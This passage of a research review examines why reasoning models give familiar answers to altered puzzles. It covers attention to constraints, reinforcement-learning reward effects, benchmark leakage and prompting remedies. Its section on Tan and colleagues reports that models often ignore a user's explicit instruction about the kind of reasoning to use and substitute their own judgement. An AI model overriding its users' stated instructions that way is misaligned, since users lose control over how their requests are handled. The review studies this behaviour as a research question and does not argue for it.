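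Changing the reasoning effort level had almost no effect on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. Across all 150 prompts, the larger model scored 39% at low effort, 37% at medium and 41% at high, while the smaller one scored 30%, 30% and 28%. Scores on these prompts seem to depend on a model's tendency to stop and object, which extra reasoning doesn't increase.

### Attention to the instructions

*When Thinking Fails* offers a possible mechanism. As a trace grows, the model may pay less attention to the conditions in the prompt. Its constraint-attention measure starts with GPT-4o marking the words that state each requirement, such as "do not use any commas". For every token that the model then writes, the measure averages the attention going to the marked words:

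α(l, t) = (1/|C|) × sum over j in C of a_j(l, t)

C is the set of marked tokens, and a_j(l, t) is the attention that layer l gives to token j when the model writes token t, averaged over the layer's attention heads. Each layer's score is the average of α over all the tokens of the final answer. The drop is the difference between the scores with and without a reasoning passage before the answer.

In most cases, reasoning lowered the model's attention to the constraints. The drop was larger when reasoning hurt compliance than when it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention often rose again around the start of the answer.

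Some drop in attention to the instructions is almost inevitable, because a model's attention at each step adds up to 100%. If it were spread evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.5%. Adding 600 tokens of reasoning would cut that to 0.125%, even if the model treated the instructions exactly as before. A model that restates a requirement in its reasoning can also attend to the restatement, and the measure doesn't count that attention.

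Dilution doesn't as easily explain why attention dropped more in the failures. If longer passages had caused both the larger drops and the failures, longer reasoning should have gone with worse results, but the study found almost no correlation between the two. The study didn't test whether raising attention to a requirement made the model obey it, so low attention may be a cause of the failures or a sign that the model was already pursuing something else. The published measurements also come from two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which were prompted to reason and had no reasoning training of the kind discussed here.

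For larger reasoning-trained models, the losses in instruction-following were small. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable requirements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on. R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for V3. By contrast, Llama 3 8B lost 16 points when a prompt told it to reason first. Some of the losses may come from how responses were marked. In one printed example, Claude wrote an Italian haiku that met every requirement, but it was marked as failing the ban on commas because Claude's reasoning contained some.

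### Where more reasoning helped

More reasoning effort has also improved accuracy on altered problems. On ReasoningTrap's altered MATH500 problems, o4-mini scored 11 points higher at medium effort than at low, whereas Qwen3-32B did worse with a larger budget on the same set. Models can also give the familiar answer without a long trace. Most of the models that Fascendini and colleagues tested gave only a short explanation, yet still treated riddles without tricks as trick questions.

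Results by effort level from 2026 are just as mixed, though the tests below don't use altered puzzles. *CaveBench* (November 2026) asks models to work out physical processes from images. On 200 six-step questions, raising the effort from low to high took Sol, an OpenAI model, from 59.5% to 74.0%, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol varied by type of apparatus. Its score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 on driven pendulums but fell from 7 to 5 on a task about stress in a loaded material. With only ten questions of each type, the fall could easily be chance. *CaveBench* suggests that extra reasoning may lead a model to attend to more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly.

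*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and the study links the harm from long reasoning to highly complex questions. In ReasoningTrap, however, the largest losses came on puzzles that need hardly any reasoning. Having models think less about easy questions and more about hard ones would therefore not prevent both kinds of failure.

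## Why reinforcement learning might strengthen the familiar route

Jang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes models keep using familiar solutions, but they acknowledge that they did not isolate the part of training responsible. Four main causes are possible, and more than one may contribute.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models pick up the habit from famous texts in pretraining, and reasoning training leaves it in place | Similar errors before and after reasoning training, especially on the best-known material | Mostly comparisons of finished models |
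| Reward on standard problems favours standard methods | More errors as training on standard problems continues, fewer if it includes altered ones | Training experiments, and comparisons of finished models |
| Test questions leaked into the training data | Errors concentrated on altered versions of leaked questions | Training experiments on leaked and new problems |
| Models learn to prefer a sensible reading to the literal one | Fewer errors when the prompt makes clear that an odd condition is deliberate | Tests of finished models, some with altered internal activity |

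The training experiments below did not include tests on altered puzzles, so they can show that a cause is plausible but not how many of the failures it explains.

### A habit left over from pretraining

A model that learned to predict text may do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was still true of o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same however probable the message is, but o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable.

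The researchers also compared common tasks with rare variants. Earlier models were much worse at forming an acronym from the second letters of words than from the first letters. o1-preview scored 99.9% and 100% on the two versions, but used far more tokens on the rare one. The accuracy gap returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse.

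Reasoning training seems to have weakened the influence of familiar text without removing it. But McCoy and colleagues compared o1-preview with other finished models, not with the model OpenAI had started from, so they couldn't measure what the reinforcement learning changed. Fascendini and colleagues also found a link between memory and error in 2026 models, where memorising a riddle lowered a model's odds of solving an altered version of it.

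This explanation accounts for the failures of ordinary models, which never had reasoning training. It doesn't by itself explain why some Qwen3 models did much worse with thinking on than off, because both modes use the same pretrained knowledge.

### A toy example of the reward

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen the habit without rewarding a model for ignoring a condition. Suppose a model has two ways to solve a problem. The familiar route applies the standard method from memory, and the careful route works from the conditions as written. On training problems that are all standard, the familiar route is right 95% of the time and the careful route 80%, because working everything out gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

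If p is the probability that the model takes the familiar route, and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is:

J = 0.95p + 0.80(1 − p)

Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable number standing in for the model's weights. A policy update changes θ in the direction that raises the average reward:

change in θ = step size × p(1 − p) × (0.95 − 0.80)

With p at 0.6 and a step size of 10, θ rises by 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.36, and p rises to about 0.68. Now suppose that the familiar route always fails on altered problems, while the careful route still succeeds 80% of the time. Repeating the update gives these results:

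| Updates | Probability of the familiar route | Accuracy on standard problems | Accuracy on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 89% | 32% |
| 1 | 68% | 90% | 25% |
| 10 | 93% | 94% | 6% |

Anyone who tested this model only on standard problems would see steady improvement. The update favours the familiar route only because that route succeeds more often. If both routes were right 80% of the time, the last bracket would be zero and p would not change.

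Adding altered problems to the training set can reverse the result. If they make up a share x of the set, the average reward is 0.95(1 − x) for the familiar route and still 0.80 for the careful route. The updates start to favour the careful route once x passes about 16%.

The example leaves out two things that could help a real model. Training can make the careful route more accurate, which would raise scores on altered problems. A model can also learn to choose its route according to the question, in which case far fewer altered problems might be enough. But training only on standard problems does little to teach it when the familiar route fails.

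### Evidence that training selects among existing routes

*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2025) found much the same process in experiments, where training mainly shifted models towards the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often, while each pattern's success rate stayed roughly constant. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's choices, mostly at points of high uncertainty about which line of reasoning to follow. On an altered puzzle, the choice between the original solution and a fresh one could well be such a point.

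*Echo Chamber* (2025) also controlled the pretraining. The researchers trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer sets, then applied reinforcement learning, which amplified one of the styles in the mixture and suppressed the others. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit from pretraining, though only in small models. Reinforcement learning on easy school problems also improved the models' results on harder mathematics.

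Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for routes that disappear during training. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is right. Models did better after reinforcement learning when allowed one response per problem, but the starting models overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems with images when both were allowed tens or hundreds of responses. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

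On the 2024 AIME, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Because so many attempts could produce correct answers by luck, the researchers read the successful responses to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's traces, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

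Based on the toy example, we would expect this narrowing if the careful route became too rare to appear even in 256 attempts. But narrowing isn't the same as ignoring a stated condition. A starting model could give the right answer to an altered puzzle at least once in 256 responses and still give the familiar answer in nearly all of them, and a user normally sees only one response.

Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning only selects from what a model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting ability. *ProRL*, cited in *Select and Improve* (2026), argues the same for prolonged training. If they are right, the narrowing depends on how developers train a model and isn't a necessary result of reinforcement learning.

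Researchers could test the reward explanation directly by training two copies of one model, one on standard problems alone and the other on a mix of standard and altered problems, and then giving both new altered puzzles. Gu and colleagues have come closest so far. They trained on questions that lacked necessary information and showed that the choice of training questions can change this kind of behaviour.

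### Models trained with different rewards

Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models built with different training objectives on their altered competition problems. These are the pass@1 scores for the models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | What the training rewarded | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary model, for comparison | 51.5% | 38.0% |
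| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Correct final answers | 43.0% | 40.5% |
| Eurus-PRIME | Reasoning that a second model judged sound | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| RM-R1 | Reasoning in line with human preferences | 44.3% | 26.5% |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Solving tasks of its own making, checked by running code | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Satori-7B | Solving problems and deciding when to reflect | 4.9% | 37.3% |

All the reasoning models scored lower than the ordinary model on the altered AIME problems, but two of them scored slightly higher on the altered MATH500 problems. Satori's AIME score of 4.9% seems to come from a fault in the test, because the judge found that only 5.7% of its AIME responses showed an understanding of the conditions, compared with 75.0% on MATH500.

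Jang and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning may make rigidity worse. They rely mainly on p-pass@1, which is less favourable to the reasoning models than the plain scores are. The plain scores don't show that reasoning models consistently do worse, or that model size has a consistent effect. At 32 billion parameters, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model scored 45.8% on the altered AIME problems, while two reasoning models scored 48.9% and 52.2%. The reasoning models also scored higher at 1.5 billion parameters.

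Absolute Zero Reasoner fits the reward explanation poorly. It trained on tasks it had made up rather than on standard problems, so its training should have favoured standard methods less. Yet it had the lowest score on MATH500 and the second lowest on AIME. It also recognised the conditions less often than the ordinary model, so its low scores could reflect a general weakness on these questions.

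These comparisons can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other differences between the models, including their training problems and prompts. The comparison model had also had instruction training, so it wasn't simply an earlier version of each reasoning model. Fu and colleagues report that both reinforcement learning and ordinary training on worked examples often make models worse at following a user's constraints, so any harm may not be specific to reinforcement learning.

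### Leaked questions and random rewards

For a famous puzzle, data leakage and the pretraining habit are nearly the same thing, because the puzzle and its solution are all over the web. Leakage is a separate problem for benchmark questions, where it can make recall look like better reasoning.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. To check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, they gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. They counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the full question.

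| Test set | Model | Completed word for word | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

In one case, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, which ask whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved the problem correctly.

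The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Each problem had five or ten steps, and answers received a higher reward the closer they were to the true value. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. With correct rewards, Qwen exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, but Llama 3.1 8B did not pass the same mark. The Qwen result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting ability, although Yue and colleagues allowed as many as 1,024 attempts.

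Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from Qwen getting used to the chat format, which had lowered its initial score. Wu and colleagues trace another part to clipping, the rule that keeps each update small. With random rewards, the updates have no useful direction on average, but clipping pushes a token's probability back if it moves more than 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and usually stays between them. So tokens that were already very likely tend to become even more likely, and a memorised solution contains many such tokens.

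In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) located some of this recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with random or wrong rewards, with the decisive signal in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons could raise or lower the model's scores on leaked questions. They found no such pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

These training experiments are good evidence that leakage produced most of the gain from meaningless rewards. They are less informative about ordinary reasoning training, where the rewards are accurate. But ReasoningTrap's competition problems come from MATH500 and past AIME papers, and Wu and colleagues found signs of leakage in Qwen3 as well, so unusually good memory of the originals may explain some of the Qwen3 models' large losses on those problems. Leakage also complicates the findings of Yue and colleagues, because a Qwen model that has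 memorised a test could also reach the right answer in 256 attempts by recalling it. However, Yue and colleagues saw the same narrowing with Llama and on coding problems, so leakage probably doesn't explain all of it.

### A preference for the sensible reading

A model may also ignore a strange condition because it has learned that strange instructions are usually mistakes. The typing-error defence is one version of this idea. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested a related conflict by telling models to use an unsuitable kind of reasoning.

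Each question suited one of three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to reach a certain conclusion, induction infers a rule from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. The prompt told the model which kind to use, often one that didn't suit the question. A language model then judged which kind the response had used, and its labels agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.84).

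Averaged over the models, 43.5% of responses ignored an unsuitable instruction and used the suitable kind of reasoning, while 18.6% followed an unsuitable instruction. Of the responses that did one or the other, about 70% therefore used the suitable kind. The tests included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Olmo families. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made the models more likely to choose the suitable kind and less likely to follow the instruction.

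Models often answered more accurately when they ignored an unsuitable instruction. On a set of formal logic questions, Qwen3-32B was right in 81% of responses where it ignored such an instruction and used suitable reasoning instead, compared with 53% of those where it followed the instruction. Training that rewards only correct answers could easily teach a model to disobey in such cases. This remains a guess, because Tan and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training.

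To look for signs of the conflict inside the models, they asked six open-weight models whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. Among correct answers, confidence averaged 0.712 when the model had followed the instruction and 0.694 when it hadn't. Among wrong answers, it averaged 0.566 and 0.483. The differences are statistically clear but tiny (0.09 and 0.12 standard deviations). They may also reflect how poorly the instruction suited the question more than whether the model ignored it, since the responses that followed the instruction include many in which it suited the question.

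The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. The probes could identify the requested kind of reasoning almost perfectly, even when the model used another. They were only moderately accurate at predicting whether the model would follow the instruction. This suggests that the models encoded the instruction but didn't follow it, much as Qwen3-32B often did with the conditions of altered puzzles. But each kind of reasoning had its own fixed prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt's wording.

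In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a probe of Qwen3-14B with thinking off separated deductive, inductive and abductive questions perfectly, but each kind came from a different dataset. Once the researchers removed information about the dataset and format, the probe did no better than chance. Its original success is therefore not evidence that the model had a separate signal for each kind of reasoning. The result doesn't rule out such a signal either, because dataset and kind matched exactly, so removing information about one necessarily removed information about the other.

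Tan and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity directly. They compared pairs of responses, one that followed the instruction and one that didn't, and averaged the difference in internal activity. Adding this average to layers 14 to 17 of Olmo3-7B, which complied least of the models they tested, increased compliance by up to 29%. Accuracy fell under some instructions, partly because the model stopped putting its answer in the required format. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction improved accuracy and made the model more often answer without showing any reasoning.

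The result shows that internal activity can affect whether a model follows instructions, but not that reinforcement learning created the preference. An instruction to use abduction also differs from a fact such as "the rabbits are permanently infertile", because a model can ignore the instruction and still solve a logic question correctly, but it needs the fact to solve the rabbit puzzle.

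## Re-reading, restating and warning as remedies

A user who suspects that a model will answer the wrong version of a question can put the question into the prompt twice, have the model restate it before solving it, or warn the model that the odd wording is deliberate. None of these simple remedies requires retraining. Researchers have tested warnings on altered puzzles, but they have tested repetition mostly on ordinary benchmarks, where there is no familiar wrong answer to avoid.

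### Giving the question twice

In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a puzzle opens like a famous one and the edit comes in its last sentence, the model processes the opening without access to the edit. Repeating the question removes this limit for the second copy, because each of its tokens can draw on the complete first copy.

*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested re-reading on models without reasoning training. The prompt gave the question, then the words "Read the question again:" and the question a second time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, re-reading raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 19.5% to 24.8% when it answered directly and from 59.0% to 61.6% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-3.5 improved in 20 of 28 comparisons. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings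 and then fell, perhaps because the repetition led the models to repeat the question themselves. The second reading added little to running time or memory use.

One of the 14 datasets, SVAMP, is close to a perturbed benchmark because its questions are variations on word problems from ASDiv, another of the 14. Without worked examples in the prompt, re-reading helped more on SVAMP than on ASDiv in all eight comparisons. For instance, when Llama 2 70B answered directly, it gained 7.0 points on SVAMP and 3.4 on ASDiv. This is only weak evidence that re-reading helps with changed wording, because the eight comparisons share the same questions, SVAMP's starting scores were usually lower and left more room to improve, and neither set consists of famous puzzles.

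In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, the whole prompt twice and told them not to reason. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Half of the 70 used a layout or task that makes a single reading especially awkward. In 21 of them the answer options came before the question, and 14 used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit. One of those tasks lists 50 names and only then asks for the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21% to 97%. Even if repetition was significantly better in all 35 of these comparisons, it must also have been better in at least 12 of the other 35. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from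 length alone.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repetition neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. According to Leviathan and colleagues, that study repeated only the question part of the prompt. Someone trying repetition on an altered puzzle should therefore repeat the whole puzzle, including the altered sentence.

### Whether reasoning makes the second copy redundant

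The benefit mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Repetition then helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question added an average of 3.1 points across five text benchmarks when the model had to answer directly, and 0.7 when it was free to reason. Both results come from ordinary prompts, not thinking mode.

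Leviathan and colleagues expected repeating the prompt to help less when models reason, because step-by-step reasoning often begins by restating parts of the question. They add that models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to do this too, which would make a second copy in the prompt redundant. Another possible explanation is that reasoning raises accuracy, which leaves fewer errors for a second copy to fix. Older results from Xu and colleagues don't fully fit either explanation. With text-davinci-003, re-reading helped less with reasoning than without it on arithmetic and common-sense questions, but more on two symbolic tasks (5.3 points with reasoning, 1.9 without). A better test of the redundancy explanation would compare the gain from a second copy in responses that restate the question with the gain in responses that don't.

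*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) examined the traces of seven reasoning-trained models, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and QwQ-32B, on problems with long prompts. All seven copied long passages of the prompt word for word, and copied more as the prompts grew. More copying was associated with lower accuracy and longer traces. Models may copy more because they are struggling, but the result shows that restating the question in the trace does not guarantee a right answer.

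Repetition still helps reasoning models with questions about images. Zhang and colleagues gave models the image and the question, then both again. Qwen3.8-27B gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points at low, medium and very high reasoning effort. A model normally processes the image before it reads the question, and nothing it writes later can change how it processed the image. The second copy of the image comes after the question, so the model can use the question when processing it. This is less of a problem with text puzzles, because the model can write the text out again in its reasoning trace.

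With thinking on, Qwen3-32B already took in the conditions of nearly all the altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap, so repeating the puzzle may help little. If re-reading made every response take in the conditions, and the added responses were right as often as those that already did, the score would rise by about one point, from 37.2% to 38.3%. With thinking off, the same calculation gives a rise of nearly seven points, from 67.7% to 74.3%. On the altered competition problems, where thinking mode missed conditions more often, it gives a rise of about four points with thinking on.

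This estimate could be too low, because a second copy might also make a condition harder to set aside later in the trace. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Leviathan and colleagues tested altered versions of famous puzzles, so the estimate can't replace an experiment. Repetition has very little downside, at least on unaltered questions.

### Restatements that lose the edit

Restating requires more of the model than re-reading, because the model has to choose the words. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), Deng and colleagues had models rephrase and expand a question before answering it, and reported better accuracy on ordinary reasoning and knowledge tasks. Rephrasing can clarify a vague question, but a model that rephrases an altered puzzle may write the famous version instead.

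o1 seems to have done this with the boat puzzle from RoR-Bench. The boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, *drifts* downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and then returns. Yan and colleagues print the summary of o1's reasoning that OpenAI showed to the user. It gives both speeds and notes that the trip from A to B takes 8 hours, but it leaves out the drifting. The table compares the solution that followed with one that starts from a list of the stated conditions.

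| | o1's restatement and solution | Solution from a list of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trip from A to B | Takes 8 hours | Drifts for 8 hours |
| Speed from A to B | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h | 3 km/h, the current alone |
| Distance | 144 km | 24 km |
| Return at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 12 hours | 2 hours |

Once the word "drifts" is gone, the rest of o1's solution is correct, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake. o1 may still have mentioned the drifting in its hidden trace, and the summary may have dropped it. o1 also failed when the question used "floating" instead of "drifting", but noticed the difference when the question used both words. These single conversations are weak evidence, but they suggest that emphasising the edit may help more than repeating everything around it.

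A model made a similar mistake on the ants puzzle when it restated "the clockwise direction" as "a direction". Some reinterpretation is excusable there because the puzzle is oddly worded, but nothing in the boat puzzle suggests that the boat was under power on the way down.

Yan and colleagues found more signs of this danger in 57 pairs of questions about images, many of them famous visual illusions. One picture shows rows of identical shaded diamonds that seem to get darker from the top row to the bottom. The original question is whether the diamonds look darker towards the bottom of the picture, and the answer is yes. The altered question is whether *each diamond* gets darker towards its own bottom, and the answer is no, because each one gets darker towards its top.

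GPT-4.5 answered 91% of the original image questions correctly and 18% of the altered ones. o1 scored 90% and 19%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, did much worse on the originals (58%) but better on the altered questions (34%). The researchers noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely to summarise where an image came from, such as by naming the illusion, while Claude usually didn't. They concluded that summarising helps with ordinary questions but makes it easier to miss a crucial detail. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that summarising caused the errors.

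In the introduction to the May 2025 version of their paper, Jang and colleagues also announce an "automated problem restatement algorithm" for reducing rigidity, and they list an effective mitigation strategy among their contributions. But they report no accuracy for restated problems. The only remedies they tested were shorter reasoning budgets and added hints.

A restatement can help if someone checks it. Malek and colleagues corrected their context-shifted versions by hand before testing them, but no one does this when a model restates a puzzle on its own. Comparing the restatement with the original, condition by condition, might reveal that the word "drifts" had been dropped, though the comparison would take extra work and could also go wrong.

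Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed only the final question. They rewrote 43 of their open-ended puzzle variants to narrow the range of possible answers. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The open version asks how the dog did it. The rewritten version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. (The dog is bald.)

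Their account of the rewriting doesn't give accuracy before and after, and a gain would be hard to interpret. The annotators tried each rewrite on the models and kept revising until the models settled on one clear answer or any remaining ambiguity wasn't due to the question's wording. That process would favour rewrites that models answer correctly. The new question also names the right answer as one of two options, which a user could do only with a good idea of the answer already.

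### Telling the model that the wording is deliberate

Researchers have tested warnings on altered questions directly. Jang and colleagues wrote their assurance that a problem contained no typing errors in three versions, based on the three ways in which they had seen conditions drop out of a trace. Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, answered altered and original competition problems with each hint:

| Hint | Altered AIME, p-pass@1 | Altered AIME, pass@1 | Original AIME, pass@1 | Altered MATH500, pass@1 | Original MATH500, pass@1 |
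|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 45.3% | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 37.5% | 73.5% | 37.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 36.0% | 69.9% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

The first hint raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on the altered problems, with no visible drop on the originals. That is much better than cutting the reasoning short, which lost more accuracy on the originals than it gained on the altered problems. The gains are uncertain, though, because there are only 34 altered AIME problems, with four responses per problem for each hint, and the paper reports margins of six to eight points on those scores. For the best of the three hints, the ranges with and without it overlap slightly, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain.

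The faulty answer key may also have contributed. On the altered problem that asks for a least value where none exists, a model that has just been told the problem is free of errors may be more willing to give the number in the key. The researchers tested the hints only on the competition problems, not on the puzzles.

Yan and colleagues tried a similar notice on far more models. It guaranteed that the problems were correct and told the model to "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". These are the results for ten of the 25 configurations on the text questions, including the ones without a solution:

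| Model | Long reasoning | Originals, without → with notice | Altered, without → with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 86.1% → 86.2% | 29.9% → 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | Yes | 86.0% → 87.1% | 24.9% → 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.5% → 86.1% | 22.7% → 26.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80.0% → 79.2% | 25.1% → 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77.3% → 72.4% | 26.8% → 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 81.9% → 79.4% | 23.8% → 27.2% |
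| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 73.7% → 61.8% | 21.4% → 27.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 80.9% → 79.0% | 26.6% → 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 72.9% → 68.5% | 21.3% → 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No | 81.9% → 44.4% | 20.9% → 31.9% |

All ten models did better on the altered questions with the notice, but none came close to its score on the originals. Treating the changes as typos therefore can't explain most of the failures, unless the models disregarded the notice.

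For Claude and Gemini Flash, long reasoning reduced both the notice's harm on the original questions and its benefit on the altered ones. With thinking on, Claude lost one point on the originals and gained four on the altered questions, compared with a loss of five and a gain of nine with thinking off. Among the models that always reason, o1 gained 11 points on the altered questions and lost none on the originals.

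Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 37 points on the originals because it began to take everyday language too literally. In one puzzle, a stranger proposes a game in which she and the player each show one side of a coin. She pays 3 yuan if both show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and the player pays her 2 yuan otherwise. Is the game fair? With the notice in the prompt, Gemini replied that it couldn't say because the question hadn't defined "fair". (The game isn't fair. If she shows heads three times in eight, at random, the player loses an eighth of a yuan per round on average, whatever the player does.)

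Averaged over all 25 configurations, the notice raised accuracy by about five points on altered questions and lowered it by about three on originals. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of the questions were altered. This average is misleading for any single model, since Gemini 2.0 Pro accounts for almost half of the total loss on originals. For o1, adding the notice to every question in the test would have been worthwhile.

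### A prompt that combines the remedies

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues combine re-reading, listing and warning in one long prompt. The model must read the problem twice, identify the question, list the given information and solve the problem step by step, then reread the question and check the answer against it. Strict rules forbid outside knowledge, memorised solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't state. If information is missing, the model should report this instead of guessing.

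| Model | Puzzle variants correct, original prompt | With the stricter prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 40 of 149 | 55 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 84 | 6.7 |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 57 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 41 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 53 | 4.7 |

All five are open models without reasoning training, and the largest gain was only 15 more puzzles out of 149. The paper also mentions an improvement of about 10% for commercial models but doesn't break it down by model. The prompt changes several things at once, so it's unclear whether the prohibitions, the second reading or the final check produced the gains. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly after watching models fail, so the gains may be smaller on puzzles not used in those revisions.

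These gains apply only to altered puzzles, and some of the rules could hurt performance on other problems. For example, solving the original riddle about the condemned man requires knowing that lions starve, a fact the riddle doesn't include. A model that followed the ban on outside knowledge couldn't use it.

### Showing the original or other altered puzzles

An example can show a model what kind of change to expect. In one test, Yan and colleagues included the original puzzle and its solution in the prompt before the altered version. In the other, they included five other altered puzzles with their solutions. The scores below are for all the altered text questions.

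| Model | Long reasoning | No example | Original puzzle shown | Original shown, plus notice | Five other altered puzzles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 29.9% | 38.2% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | Yes | 24.9% | 35.7% | 38.1% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 22.7% | 28.4% | 29.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 26.6% | 32.7% | 41.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 26.8% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
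| GPT-4o | No | 21.3% | 23.8% | 31.4% | 31.3% |

Showing the original helped all six models here, and on balance it also helped with MATH-Perturb's hard versions, perhaps because seeing both versions together made the difference easier to spot. It could easily have made the models do worse, since it puts the familiar solution in front of them.

Showing a model the original puzzle before the altered one doesn't always lead it to the right answer. One original is a version of the bridge-and-torch puzzle in which people swim across a river and share a single swimming ring instead of a torch. The altered version adds that the first three people can swim and that only non-swimmers need the ring, so everyone can cross at once in 10 minutes, with the slowest person using the ring. o1 was given the original and its solution first, but its answer still had someone bring the ring back.

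Showing the original is also of limited practical use, because the user has to know which famous puzzle the question resembles. Other altered puzzles are easier to supply, since the same five could go in front of every question. They raised o1's score by 14 points and R1's by 5, which suggests that such examples help somewhat even with different puzzles. Yan and colleagues report these scores only for altered questions, so it is unknown whether a prompt full of trick puzzles would lead a model to treat ordinary questions as trick questions.

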